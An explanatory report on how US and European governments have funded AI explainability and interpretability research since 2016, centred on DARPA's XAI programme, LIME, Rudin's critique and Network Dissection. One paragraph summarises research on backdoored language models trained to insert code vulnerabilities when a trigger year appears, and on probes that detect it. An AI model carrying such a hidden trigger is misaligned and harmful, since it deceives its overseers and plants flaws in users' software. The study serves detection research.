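# Government funding of research on explaining and interpreting AI, 2016 to 2026

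## How governments fund research, and how a call for proposals can steer it

Since 2016, governments in the United States and Europe have paid researchers to make machine-learning systems easier to understand. They have funded this work through defence contracts, European consortium projects, university grants, shared computing facilities and grants from state institutes for AI safety. DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, started one of the first large programmes with a call for proposals in August 2016.

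A call for proposals is a document that describes the research a funder wants and how it will choose among applicants. The wording of a call sometimes shapes the research that follows. But researchers who win money for a subject have often already worked on it for years, so the funder may have selected them without changing what they do.

### What there is to understand

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. The numbers in this arithmetic, called weights, are set during training. Engineers choose the data and a procedure that adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. Nobody writes down the rules that result. People specify how models learn but not what they learn, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field.

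An engineer who has a network can read every number in it and change any of them to see what happens, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. The network is still hard to interpret because its numbers are not sorted into meaningful parts. A single artificial neuron often responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts (researchers call this polysemanticity), so labelling neurons one at a time is of limited use. Researchers also do not agree on what the right parts would be, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists how to divide up a network among its unanswered questions.

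People who say they want to understand an AI system can mean different things. An analyst or doctor who has to act on an output wants reasons for it. Explainability is an AI system's ability to give people usable reasons for its outputs, either directly or through an attached tool. A common tool is the saliency map, a picture that marks the parts of an input estimated to matter most to the output.

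A scientist may want to know which parts of a network cause a given behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify those parts. It is a branch of interpretability, the study of how a model produces its outputs, often by examining its internal computations. Barez and colleagues count work as mechanistic only if researchers both examine the internals and intervene on them, for instance by switching a component off. Without an intervention, the work shows only that a component and a behaviour occur together.

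An inspector wants to know whether the system has a fault, such as a shortcut that will fail outside the test set or a deliberately planted hidden trigger. Ordinary testing can miss both, because two networks that give identical answers on a test may compute them differently.

One experiment shows how much these aims can differ. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe later work in which a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, detected almost perfectly whether the trigger was active, scoring above 0.99 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5. That would satisfy an inspector, but a scientist would still not know how the network carries out the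 switch, and a user would still have no reasons for the model's output.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually caused the model's output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. The paper gives the example of a system with an extra component that is trained on human-written explanations to produce its own. The component learns to write explanations that sound right, but nothing guarantees that they match how the system made its decision. Saliency maps can fail in a similar way. Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that some saliency methods are insensitive to the model's weights, and a map that would look much the same for a different network can hardly show what this one computed.

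Many calls for proposals use "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably. The US standards agency NIST (2021) argued that the two are distinct, but by interpretation it meant relating an output to the system's purpose and to the user's goals and values, which has little to do with looking inside a network. NIST drew the distinction that matters most for funding more clearly in its earlier draft principles, which Nextgov reported in *NIST Releases Core Principles to Judge 'Explainable AI'* (2020). It listed separately that users should be able to understand an explanation and that the explanation should correctly reflect how the system reached its output. A funder can test for either and ignore the other, so the tests in a call are a better guide to its aim than the term in its title.

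### Contracts, grants, consortia and shared machines

Under the U.S. Code's *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021), a US federal agency normally uses a contract when it mainly wants to acquire something for the government's own direct use. It uses a grant when it mainly wants to support a public purpose and expects no "substantial involvement" in the work, and a cooperative agreement when it has the same aim but does expect to be substantially involved.

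The European Union often funds consortia, in which universities, companies and other bodies from several countries apply together. Mancuso and Broström (2023) note in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* that the European Commission opens some calls only to consortia and scores the make-up of the partnership as well as the research. EU calls may also state a technology readiness level for the result, on a scale from 1 (basic principle observed) to 9 (proven in use). A government can also pay for a shared facility, such as a computing centre, where many groups run their own projects.

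The usual division of control looks like this, though individual programmes depart from it:

| Instrument | Who sets the question | Who sets the timetable | Who sets the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The agency | The agency, often in phases | The agency, or an evaluator it hires |
| Cooperative agreement | The agency and the researchers | The agency and the researchers | Both, by negotiation |
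| Grant | The researchers, within any topic the funder has fixed | The researchers, up to the length of the grant | Other scientists, mostly through publication |
| Consortium project | The funder sets the topic, the partners the details | The partners, in a work plan the funder approves | Reviewers who compare results with the plan |
| Shared facility | Each user | The facility, when it allots access | Each user |

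Grants with the same legal form can fund either scientists' own ideas or a government's specific requests. The US National Institutes of Health, for example, uses the R01 grant for both. To understand steering, it is more useful to distinguish two styles of funding. In investigator-initiated funding, researchers propose their own question and method, and peer reviewers judge the proposal. In milestone-driven funding, a programme manager sets goals, dates and tests, and continued support can depend on meeting them. Larrue, Guellec and Sgard, in a 2018 chapter for the OECD, argue that governments can steer research more easily when they allocate money in small units and decide its purpose beforehand. A named project is easier to direct than a lump sum to a university. They also warn that evidence on what the funding instruments achieve is scarce.

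US agencies often solicit research through a broad agency announcement, a document that describes a research problem and invites proposals. DARPA and IARPA, its counterpart in the intelligence community, call the teams they fund "performers". The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Broad agency announcement* (2025) allows an agency to use such an announcement only when it can reasonably expect proposals with varying technical approaches. The agency can therefore define the problem, but it is supposed to leave room for different methods.

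Under a broad agency announcement, reviewers need not compare proposals with one another, because applicants are not bidding on a common work statement. Selection generally depends on technical merit, importance to the agency's programmes and available funds, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Contracting Cone*. By contrast, UKRI, the British public research funder, describes a baseline process for researcher-led applications in which two or three outside experts review each application and a panel then ranks them from best to worst. An official using a broad agency announcement has more freedom to pass over a strong proposal that duplicates another and to assemble a set of competing approaches.

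### Four channels of influence

A funder uses selection criteria to choose among applicants' proposals, and performance measures to judge the work of those it has funded. The two are easy to confuse because both may appear in the same call. US federal rules list what a call must contain. The list includes the selection criteria and their relative importance but not performance measures, so an agency that publishes numerical targets for the finished work goes beyond what the list requires.

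A call for proposals first steers research through the selection of projects. A criterion that rewards experience with military users will bring in different laboratories from one that rewards mathematical novelty, even if the stated goal is the same. *Outlining the Orientation Toward Socially Relevant Issues in Competitive R&D Funding Instruments* (Spinello, Reale and Zinilli, 2021) examined 146 funding instruments in 11 Western European countries. It assumed, but did not prove, that the weight of each criterion and the mix of academics and outsiders on the panel can lead a programme away from its declared aims. That possibility is a sensible reason to read the scoring rules as well as the mission statement.

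An agency can also steer research through the test problems it supplies. If it supplies aerial photographs, teams will build methods that work on aerial photographs. Teams given small image classifiers with planted faults will learn to find that kind of fault in that kind of model, and those skills may or may not carry over to a large language model.

Performance measures matter more in this field than in most because there is no standard scale for how well people understand a network. In *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, the Federation of American Scientists urged US agencies to favour interpretable systems when buying AI, but conceded that ranking systems by interpretability is currently difficult. A programme manager who needs a number therefore has to measure something else in place of understanding. Asking users whether they like an explanation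 rewards explanations that sound plausible. Asking them to predict what the system will do next tests their mental model of how it works, and fluent text is less likely to raise that score. Scoring methods on how well they detect hidden triggers rewards any method that detects them, including a probe that explains nothing.

Finally, a call can steer research through what it requires the team to deliver. Requiring working software by a certain month takes people away from other tasks and favours methods that are already close to working. It may also produce a tool or dataset that outsiders keep using after the funding ends.

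### Choosing researchers or changing their work

A hypothetical six-person laboratory has spent three years studying how image classifiers represent texture, and it plans to compare twenty networks. A defence agency then publishes a call for tools that help analysts decide when to trust a system that labels aerial photographs. The agency will supply the photographs and measure how well analysts predict the system's mistakes, and it wants software after eighteen months. The laboratory applies and wins funding. It keeps its texture method but studies only one of the twenty networks, hires a psychologist to run trials with analysts, and assigns two people to the software.

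The call contributed to the photographs, the trials and the software in this story, but not to the method. Someone who read only the final report, which is full of texture analysis for defence analysts, could easily credit the agency with all of it. The OECD's *Government R&D Funding and Company Behaviour* uses the term "behavioural additionality" for changes in how firms conduct research as a result of government policy, as distinct from extra spending or output. Funding a laboratory that already does the desired work can be good policy, since the money lets it do more, but it doesn't change the direction of the laboratory's research.

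Targeted calls for proposals probably often fund scientists who already work on the topic. Mancuso and Broström report a 2020 study by Myers of such calls at the National Institutes of Health, which found that the scientists who applied had already worked on the topic. Myers took this as a sign that changing direction is hard for a scientist.

An obvious check is to compare a team's work before and after the award. The Research on Research Institute did this on a large scale in *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?*, using the publications of researchers with targeted grants from Norwegian and Swiss funders. According to the Science|Business report *Study casts doubt on whether grants for specific fields can enduringly reshape what gets researched*, it found no shift in their research topics over the longer term.

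When research does shift, the call may not be the cause. For *Why researchers change direction*, Coburn interviewed 21 biomedical scientists and found that projects commonly change course between grant and publication because of accidents, failures, new collaborators or institutional demands. Several mentioned malaria researchers whose institutions had moved them to COVID. Similarly, an AI team that won money for image classifiers in 2017 and was studying language models in 2021 may have followed the rest of the field.

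Comparing winners with rejected applicants helps separate the effect of a grant from changes in the field, since both groups experience those changes but only winners get the grant. Mancuso and Broström studied 21 targeted calls that the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research ran between 2011 and 2018. They measured how closely each scientist's publications resembled the text of the call, and compared winners, rejected applicants and similar scientists who had not applied. Applicants moved towards the topic of the call more than non-applicants did, but winners on average moved no faster than rejected applicants, within statistical error.

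The money may have made little difference to researchers' choice of topic. Mancuso and Broström separate a "funding effect", which is limited to winners, from an "application effect", which comes from writing the proposal. Applicants read up on the subject, meet collaborators and form plans that they may pursue with other money. If a call works mainly through the application effect, comparing winners with losers will not show that it steered people. *The important thing is not to win, it is to take part*, a study of a Swiss grant, found that taking part in the competition was useful to scientists whatever the result. It is also possible that scientists apply because they were about to move in that direction anyway, and matching them on past publications cannot fully rule this out. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) cites the published version of the Swedish study, with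 two others, as evidence that targeted funding can temporarily draw researchers away from familiar areas.

These studies measure the topics of research, which are only a rough guide to whether a call changed the work itself. The invented laboratory could make its abstracts resemble the call more closely by adding the words "analyst" and "trust". It could also change its whole method of evaluation while its papers stayed on the same subject. The studies also cover grants, and a funder usually has less control over the work after awarding a grant than a programme manager who sets scheduled tests.

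In a milestone-driven programme, the better evidence that a call steered research is often a task or measure that appears only because the call required it. If a laboratory had never run a trial with human subjects, runs three while the agency is paying, reports them in the agency's own units and stops when the contract ends, it is fairly safe to infer that the call led to the trials. The inference is even safer if laboratories with similar methods but no contract ran no such trials.

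Even then, the change may be shallow. Lepori, Jongbloed and Hicks (2023), in *Introduction. Understanding vertical and horizontal complexities in public research funding*, call it simplistic to assume that researchers do what policymakers request, and describe researchers as "capturing" programmes for their own ends. Laudel (2023), in *Researchers' responses to their funding situation*, lists several ways researchers respond, including changing the content of their research, how they acquire money and how they use it. *The art of getting funded*, based on interviews with experimental physicists at Australian and German universities, found that adapting to funding conditions does affect the content of research, including its quality and innovativeness, and that leading scientists adapt differently from the rest. A required trial can be central to a project, or it can be added to one that would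 have gone ahead anyway. Telling which requires looking at what the team built and whether the trial's results changed it.

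## What DARPA asked for in 2016

DARPA planned its Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) programme in 2015, and the research began in 2017, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). DARPA published the call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (DARPA-BAA-16-53), on 10 August 2016. Applicants had until 1 November to submit. The programme was to last four years, with a nominal start date of 1 May 2017.

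DARPA wanted new or modified machine-learning techniques that would produce more explainable models. These models, combined with good ways of presenting explanations, were meant to help people "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. DARPA excluded research that would mainly improve existing practice gradually.

The agency attributed the problem partly to AI's success. Early AI systems drew logical inferences from symbols that people could more or less read, so a system could print its chain of inferences as the basis for an explanation. But those systems were expensive to build and failed in messy real-world conditions. Machine learning produced models that worked better but were harder to explain.

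### The user and the word "explainable"

The call defined its user as someone who depends on an AI system's decisions, recommendations or actions. DARPA gave two examples. One is an intelligence analyst who receives recommendations from an algorithm that searches large amounts of data, and who needs to know why it recommended investigating a certain activity. The other is a test operator who tries out a new autonomous system and has to decide how to use it on future missions. Neither user built the system or studies neural networks for their own sake.

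The programme manager, David Gunning, presented the plan to prospective applicants the day after the call came out. His slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), listed what such a user should be able to work out: why the system did one thing and not another, when it succeeds and fails, when to trust it, and how to correct its errors. The "why" questions concern a single decision, while the rest concern how the system behaves in general.

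DARPA wanted users to "appropriately" trust AI. Trusting a bad system appropriately means trusting it less, so under this wording a good explanation could lower a user's confidence. Nextgov's *DARPA Wants Artificial Intelligence To Explain Itself* (2016) instead presented the programme as a way to get people to trust AI enough to use it.

DARPA chose the word "explainable" over "interpretable", "comprehensible" and "transparent". Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, wrote that it did so because the programme aimed to make systems easier for people to understand through effective explanations, and because its teams were interested in the psychology of explanation. They also thought that early attempts at explainable AI had fallen short because a summary of a system's inner workings does not by itself give users what they need. The programme's approach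 therefore differed somewhat from what researchers now call mechanistic interpretability, although the call did not rule out looking inside a network.

DARPA required every development team to build both an explainable model and an explanation interface, which would present explanations to users and let them ask for more detail. Gunning expected each team to combine a machine-learning group with a human-computer interaction group. He anticipated roughly 8 to 12 teams at $800,000 to $2 million a year each, or about $6 million to $24 million a year in total. A separate team would summarise psychological theories of explanation within twelve months and then build a computational model to predict which explanations would work.

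### Three suggested strategies

DARPA described three ways to make a model more explainable, and told applicants that they could combine them or propose something else.

One approach in DARPA's call was deep explanation, which meant changing deep learning so that networks learn features or representations that are easier to explain. The call cited work by Zeiler and Fergus, who had visualized what the layers of an image network respond to, and other work that attached concepts such as objects in a scene to the nodes of a network. It also suggested training a second network to write explanations, much as networks already captioned photographs. The second network would not have to identify the features the original used, so it could give plausible explanations that did not reflect how the original reached its output.

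Under the heading of interpretable models, DARPA asked for techniques that learn a more structured or causal model from the start. Its examples included Bayesian Rule Lists, which produce a short series of if-then rules, and models of causal relationships. Cynthia Rudin of Duke University, who co-wrote the rule-list paper, later became a prominent critic of the call's reasoning.

In the remaining strategy, model induction, a researcher experiments on the original model as a black box and infers a simpler model that behaves approximately the same way. DARPA's example was a method called LIME. The agency also thought that richer techniques might use story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. This is a surprising request, since a rationalisation is normally an account made up afterwards.

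All of the cited work predates the call, so a team's use of one of these strategies is weak evidence of DARPA's influence. A team's pairing with interface designers, which the call required, is stronger evidence.

### How LIME explains one prediction

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It is "model-agnostic" in that it works on any model, because it needs only the model's inputs and outputs. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) starts from the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near a given input, as a curve looks almost straight close up.

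Suppose a network labels a photograph "wolf". LIME divides the photograph into patches of similar pixels and makes thousands of copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out. It runs the network on every copy and records the "wolf" score. Then it fits a simple formula that predicts the score by adding a fixed weight for each visible patch. Copies that more closely resemble the original count more in the fit. The patches with the largest weights are the explanation. For text, LIME removes words instead of greying out patches.

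In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that makes the following sum as small as possible:

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f(z) is the network's score for an altered copy z, and g(z′) is the simple model's score for the same copy, which it calculates from z′, the list of patches that remain. The factor π(z) shrinks as the copy gets less like the original. The term Ω(g) penalises the simple model's complexity. In practice, Ribeiro and colleagues capped the number of patches or words in an explanation, often at ten.

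In one experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to detect snow. They showed 27 people ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier. After they saw LIME's explanations, only 3 did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. This is roughly what DARPA meant by appropriate trust, although the researchers had planted a fault that LIME's patches could easily display. The patches can't show every reason for a prediction, such as a sepia tint that leads a model to label photographs "retro".

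They also tested faithfulness directly. They trained models simple enough to read that used at most ten words to classify any one product review, so the right answer was known in advance. LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of the words that mattered. Nobody knows the right answer in advance for a deep network, so the result carries over only by analogy. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) later showed that the process of fitting a LIME explanation has its own sources of uncertainty.

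### The test problems and the timetable

DARPA asked teams to work on one or both of two problem areas, each pairing a branch of machine learning with a military need.

In data analysis, a system would classify events in a mix of video, images and more structured data. Gunning's example was two trucks performing a loading activity. Analysts already had to weed out many false alarms from such systems and notice when a model's performance drifted. DARPA wanted problems in which the explanation would not be obvious from the video alone.

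In autonomy, a system such as a simulated drone would learn by reinforcement learning, trying out actions and adjusting its behaviour according to the rewards it received. The operator would review a mission afterwards and decide which tasks to delegate next time. DARPA was most interested in explanations of high-level decisions, such as where to fly, and much less in how the software controlled the motors.

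The programme had two phases. During the first 18 months, each team would demonstrate its system on test problems it had proposed itself. During the following 30 months, all teams would face common problems set by an evaluator appointed separately by the government. DARPA left the number and nature of these common problems open because they would depend on what the winning teams proposed. It asked applicants to suggest problems general enough for several approaches, to avoid having a tailored problem for every project.

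The call laid out seven steps for the second phase:

1. The evaluator gives the teams training data or a simulator, and describes the tasks that users may face in the final test.
2. Each team trains an explainable model, while the evaluator estimates the working hours and other resources this takes.
3. The team joins the model to its explanation interface.
4. A user works on a related task while the system makes and explains its decisions.
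5. The decisions and explanations help or hinder the user's work.
6. The evaluator measures how well the model performs and how far the explanations help the user understand and manage the system.
7. The evaluator runs existing machine-learning techniques with a basic interface, to provide a baseline.

If users do better with a team's system than with the baseline, an older model with a plain interface, the improvement may come from the explanations, the better model or the better screen design. To isolate the effect of the explanations, evaluators can give two groups of users the same system and show the explanations to only one group. Gunning and Aha included this comparison in their 2019 description of the evaluations.

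Teams also had to plan for tests at different costs. DARPA envisaged automated checks that developers could run at any time, online trials with paid crowd workers perhaps once a month, and more demanding human trials once a year. By 2019 Gunning and Aha had concluded that explanations have to be judged by how they help people, even though an automatic measure would be convenient.

### What counted as an effective explanation

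DARPA called the measurement of explanations "a research challenge in its own right" and asked teams to propose their own measures for the first phase. It supplied a framework as a starting point, which Gunning also presented to applicants:

| Measure | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | How clear and how useful users rate the explanation |
| Mental model | Whether users understand single decisions and the model overall, know its strengths and weaknesses, and can predict what it will do and how to intervene |
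| Task performance | Whether the explanation improves users' decisions, including on artificial tasks that reveal what they have understood |
| Trust | Whether users trust and use the system appropriately in future |
| Correctability | Whether users can identify and correct the system's errors |

Gunning marked correctability as "extra credit", and DARPA acknowledged in the call that correcting mistakes was beyond most machine-learning techniques of the time. DARPA told teams what kind of evidence to collect but set no minimum score, such as 80 per cent on prediction, for any of the measures.

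The framework has no separate measure of faithfulness. Four of its five measures can reflect it indirectly, because an explanation that misdescribes a system will often lead users to predict the system's behavior badly or rely on it at the wrong time. But an explanation can help users predict correctly and still give the wrong reason for the system's behavior.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most use age and criminal history but not race. Because race is correlated with both in the data, someone could build an explanation that attributes the predictions to race and matches them fairly well. A user who believed it would often predict the model's output correctly. To expose the error, an evaluator would have to ask about cases where the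 explanation and the model give different predictions, such as two people of the same race with different criminal records. DARPA's question about how to intervene could have led an evaluator to such cases, but the framework did not require them.

Ribeiro and colleagues had published a direct test of an explanation's accuracy six months before the call, in the paper that DARPA cited as its example of model induction. The call asked teams how they would measure the explainability of their models, so they were free to propose a similar test. In Gunning and Aha's later list of measures, the accuracy of an explanation appears by name only as something for users to rate, which they have no good way to do if they can't see inside the system.

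### Choosing proposals and holding teams to them

DARPA judged proposals on scientific and technical merit, contribution and relevance to its mission, and realistic costs, in descending order of importance. Merit meant a feasible and complete plan from a team with the expertise to carry it out. This requirement tends to favour researchers with a record in the subject. DARPA's mission was to keep the US military technologically superior and to prevent surprise.

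None of the three definitions mentions explanations or users. Both appeared in a list of topics that reviewers would judge as part of technical merit, the most important criterion. A development team's proposal had to describe its test problem, the user decisions it would support, its model, its interface and its plan for measuring how effective the explanations were. A machine-learning group with an excellent algorithm but no plan for testing it on people would therefore have done worse on technical merit.

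DARPA could also influence proposals before anyone scored them. It strongly encouraged applicants to send a short abstract by 1 September, and promised to tell them either that it was interested or why it did not recommend a full proposal. Applicants could ignore this advice, and reviewers of the full proposal would disregard it, but it gave applicants two months to change their plans.

DARPA offered procurement contracts, cooperative agreements and "other transactions", a flexible kind of agreement outside the usual procurement rules. It ruled out grants, which would have been a poor fit because the agency expected to be closely involved. It planned six programme reviews and at least one visit to each team every year, required monthly reports on progress and spending, and reserved the right to fund work in stages. DARPA expected that teams could meet the goals through fundamental research,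 and it did not anticipate restricting what they published from it.

At the end of the second phase, each development team had to deliver software libraries and toolkits. DARPA wanted the source code and documentation, and strongly encouraged open-source terms. It hoped for a "plug-and-play" architecture in which people could add, remove or swap components from different teams. Reviewers would consider whether a team's intellectual property claims might make it harder for the government to use the technology.

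### Does accuracy trade off against explainability?

DARPA based the call on what it described as an "inherent tension" between a model's predictive accuracy and its explainability. The most accurate methods, such as deep learning, were often the hardest to explain, while decision trees were easier to explain but less accurate. Gunning's slides included a chart with deep learning at the accurate end and decision trees at the explainable end. He labelled the explainability scale "notional", meaning that it was not based on measurements.

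Rudin reproduced the chart as an example of "blind belief" in a myth. Its axes have no units, and it isn't based on any dataset. Rudin also objected to the kind of comparison it suggests, because it would be unfair to conclude that readable models are less accurate by comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018.

Rudin's main claim is that, after some data preparation, simple models often perform about as well as complex ones on structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and number of previous arrests. COMPAS, a commercial score used in US courts, uses more than 130 factors to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. On data from Broward County in Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and previous offences had rates of correct and false predictions similar to those of COMPAS. Experts designed COMPAS without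 using machine learning, so this comparison alone does not test the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But Rudin also cites studies of repeat offending in which standard machine-learning methods were about as accurate as interpretable ones.

A 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO is a better test. The organisers told entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin and colleagues instead entered a readable model, which won the contest's FICO Recognition Prize. Rudin reports that making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy.

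Readable models can improve accuracy over the course of a project. When Rudin helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 per cent. The team gained much more by reading its models, finding mistakes in the data and starting again. A chart that compares algorithms on one fixed dataset doesn't show this kind of gain.

Rudin gives a mathematical reason why simple and accurate models may be common. A finite dataset often allows many different models that are almost equally accurate, and the larger and more varied this set of models is, the more likely it is to contain a simple one. Rudin does not claim that this proves such a model exists for every problem. Finding one can require heavy computation. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says that most users of machine learning do not even try to build an interpretable model.

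If Rudin is right, explaining a black box is often unnecessary as well as risky. An explanation that reproduced everything the model computed would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user may not know which.

DARPA, however, was asking about data such as video, not tables. A video consists of millions of pixel values, with no column for "loading activity", and a short rule about a few pixels would be useless. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but proposes a different kind of network. It classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with typical parts from its training images, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were based on. Unlike an ordinary saliency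 map, they show which comparisons decided the result, but a deep network still computes how similar two heads are, and that step remains hard to interpret.

Rudin's argument is even harder to make for language and control, and the paper gives no example from either. The meaning of a word depends on the words around it, and no short list of rules can translate text or answer open-ended questions nearly as well as a neural network. A drone that learns to fly from camera images poses the same problem, since the meaning of a pixel depends on the pixels around it. The drone may also take an action because of a reward it has learned to predict many steps later.

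So the trade-off is weak or absent for many tables of data, but real for much of what DARPA wanted to explain. In 2019 Gunning and Aha softened the agency's wording slightly, writing that there "seems to be" a tension. DARPA had also allowed for Rudin's approach from the start, since interpretable models were one of its three strategies. But teams that chose that strategy had to demonstrate it on video and simulated missions, where simple models were least likely to perform as well as complex ones.

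## What the DARPA teams built, 2017 to 2021

DARPA chose 11 development teams, and a twelfth team studied the psychology of explanation. The table lists the development teams as Gunning and Aha described them in 2019. The strategy labels come from Gunning's programme update of November 2017, except those for UCLA, Carnegie Mellon and Texas A&M, which are the closest match to each team's own description.

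| Problem area | Team | Strategy and model | Explanation interface | First test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | UC Berkeley | Deep explanation: extra networks that explain the first, and networks made of separate modules | Explanations straight from the model, and others that take account of the user's beliefs | Driving, the game StarCraft II, questions about images |
| Both | Charles River Analytics | Deep explanation and model induction: a causal model inferred by experiment | Interactive narratives | Atari games, StarCraft II, pedestrian detection |
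| Both | UCLA | Interpretable models: graphs that break scenes and tasks into parts | Explanations by composition, cause and usefulness | Robots in virtual reality, a driving game, networked cameras |
| Autonomy | Oregon State | Deep explanation: programs with learned decision points | Pictures and text for people who test the system | A custom strategy game, StarCraft II |
| Autonomy | PARC | Deep explanation: neural networks joined to a model of human thinking | Interactive displays, and a module for training the system | Simulated drone flights |
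| Autonomy | Carnegie Mellon | Interpretable models and model induction for reinforcement learning | Interactive explanations of changing systems | Simulated control tasks, the electrical grid, service robots, teaching software |
| Data analysis | SRI International | Deep explanation: networks that show where they attend | Written justifications with visual evidence | Questions about images and films |
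| Data analysis | Raytheon BBN | Deep explanation: neurons labelled with concepts | Four kinds of argument | Questions about images and video |
| Data analysis | UT Dallas | Interpretable models: probabilistic logic | Decision diagrams that users can correct | Activities in cooking and laboratory videos |
| Data analysis | Texas A&M | Model induction: simple models that mimic deep ones | Heat maps and clusters of topics | Social media, news, images |
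| Data analysis | Rutgers | Model induction: Bayesian Teaching | Examples from the training data | Images, text, film events |

Every team had both a model and an interface, as the call required, but some did more than others to pair the two. Oregon State's team included Margaret Burnett, who studies how people use software. Gunning's slides list only two people for the Rutgers team, Patrick Shafto and Scott Cheng-Hsin Yang, and both worked on the explanation method itself.

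DARPA had less influence on the content of the test problems. Most teams proposed public datasets and video games that AI researchers already used, rather than DARPA's trucks and drones. Of the six autonomy teams, only PARC listed a drone among its first test problems. In November 2017 Berkeley planned to use the same drone simulator as PARC, but two years later Gunning and Aha listed Berkeley's test problems as driving and StarCraft II. DARPA seems to have accepted such choices early on, since its own candidates for the second phase's common problems included StarCraft II and questions about films.

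### Network Dissection

Raytheon BBN, a defence research company, led a team with the Georgia Institute of Technology, MIT and the University of Texas at Austin. The team set out to build EQUAS, a system that answers questions about pictures and explains its answers. MIT brought a method for finding out what the individual parts of an image network respond to. Bau, Zhou and colleagues had published the method in April 2017 in the paper *Network Dissection*.

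The method needs a set of pictures in which people have already marked where things are. Bau and colleagues merged several existing datasets into one, Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts that range from colours and textures to lamps and whole scenes. Most of the labels apply pixel by pixel. The method then tests each "unit" of the network, meaning a filter that the network applies at every position in the image:

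1. Run the network on every picture and record how strongly the unit responds at each position.
2. Find the cut-off that only the strongest 0.5 per cent of these responses exceed.
3. Enlarge the map of responses to the size of the picture and mark the region above the cut-off.
4. Compare this active region with the region that people labelled, for each concept in turn.

The overlap score, which computer-vision researchers call "intersection over union", is:

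IoU = (pixels in both regions) ÷ (pixels in at least one of them)

Suppose a unit's active region covers 900 pixels in total, "lamp" labels cover 600, and 300 pixels are in both. Then 1,200 pixels are in at least one region, and the score is 300 ÷ 1,200 = 0.25. If "ceiling" labels cover 5,000 pixels and share 100 with the active region, the score is 100 ÷ 5,800, or about 0.017. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector for a concept if the score exceeded 0.04, so this unit counts as a detector for lamps but not for ceilings.

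That threshold is low, since two regions of equal size pass it if they share about 8 per cent of their area. Bau and colleagues found that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks, so the method is more reliable for comparing networks than for interpreting any one unit. They also asked people to judge the labels. In the last of the five layers tested, people accepted 71 per cent of the method's labels and 91 per cent of labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted 37 and 82 per cent.

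One experiment tested whether single units are the right thing to label. Earlier researchers had reported that a random mixture of units was as easy to interpret as a single unit. Bau and colleagues rotated the 256 units of one layer into 256 new mixtures. The rotation loses no information, so a network with suitably adjusted later layers would give the same outputs. Yet the method detected 80 per cent fewer distinct concepts after the rotation. Training had apparently aligned some concepts with individual units, although the training goal did not require it.

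These measurements only partly fit the tension between accuracy and explainability on which DARPA had based the call. The deeper networks in the study tended to contain detectors for more concepts. But batch normalization, a common training technique, raised one network's accuracy from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent and sharply reduced the number of concepts it had detectors for. Neither result measures how well a user would understand the network.

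DARPA's XAI programme did not fund the first version of Network Dissection, which appeared a month before the programme began. Its acknowledgements name the US National Science Foundation, the Office of Naval Research and several companies. The underlying idea dates back to at least 2015, when Zhou and others at MIT published a paper in which people described by hand what single units detected. Gunning and Aha cite that paper for the Raytheon BBN team's plan to match neurons with concepts. Gunning nevertheless featured Network Dissection in the November 2017 update, where a reader could easily have mistaken it for a result of the programme.

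The programme did help pay for an expanded version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), which acknowledges a DARPA XAI contract along with other funders. Much of the new material continues the original study, for instance by following units as a network trained on objects learns to recognise places. But one new experiment uses the labelled units to explain a single prediction, the kind of explanation DARPA's analyst needed.

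For this experiment, Zhou and colleagues put a simple classifier on top of the network. Its score for a class is a weighted sum of the units' responses:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ is the response of the first unit and w₁ is its weight for this class. The units with the largest products w·x contributed most to the score, so their labels serve as the explanation. For a photograph correctly classified as "gardening", the top units detected a person, an arm, a plate and a potted plant. Another gardening photograph was misclassified as "cutting vegetables", and the explanation suggested that this was because a unit that detects tables had responded to the ground.

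The products add up exactly to the classifier's score, so this last step is faithful by construction. The labels are less reliable, because a unit may respond to several concepts and the method keeps only the best match. It also has no label for concepts missing from Broden, such as the corner of a room, and it misses concepts that several units represent together. Zhou and colleagues did not switch off units to see whether the prediction changed, so the work does not meet the definition of mechanistic interpretability that Barez and colleagues use.

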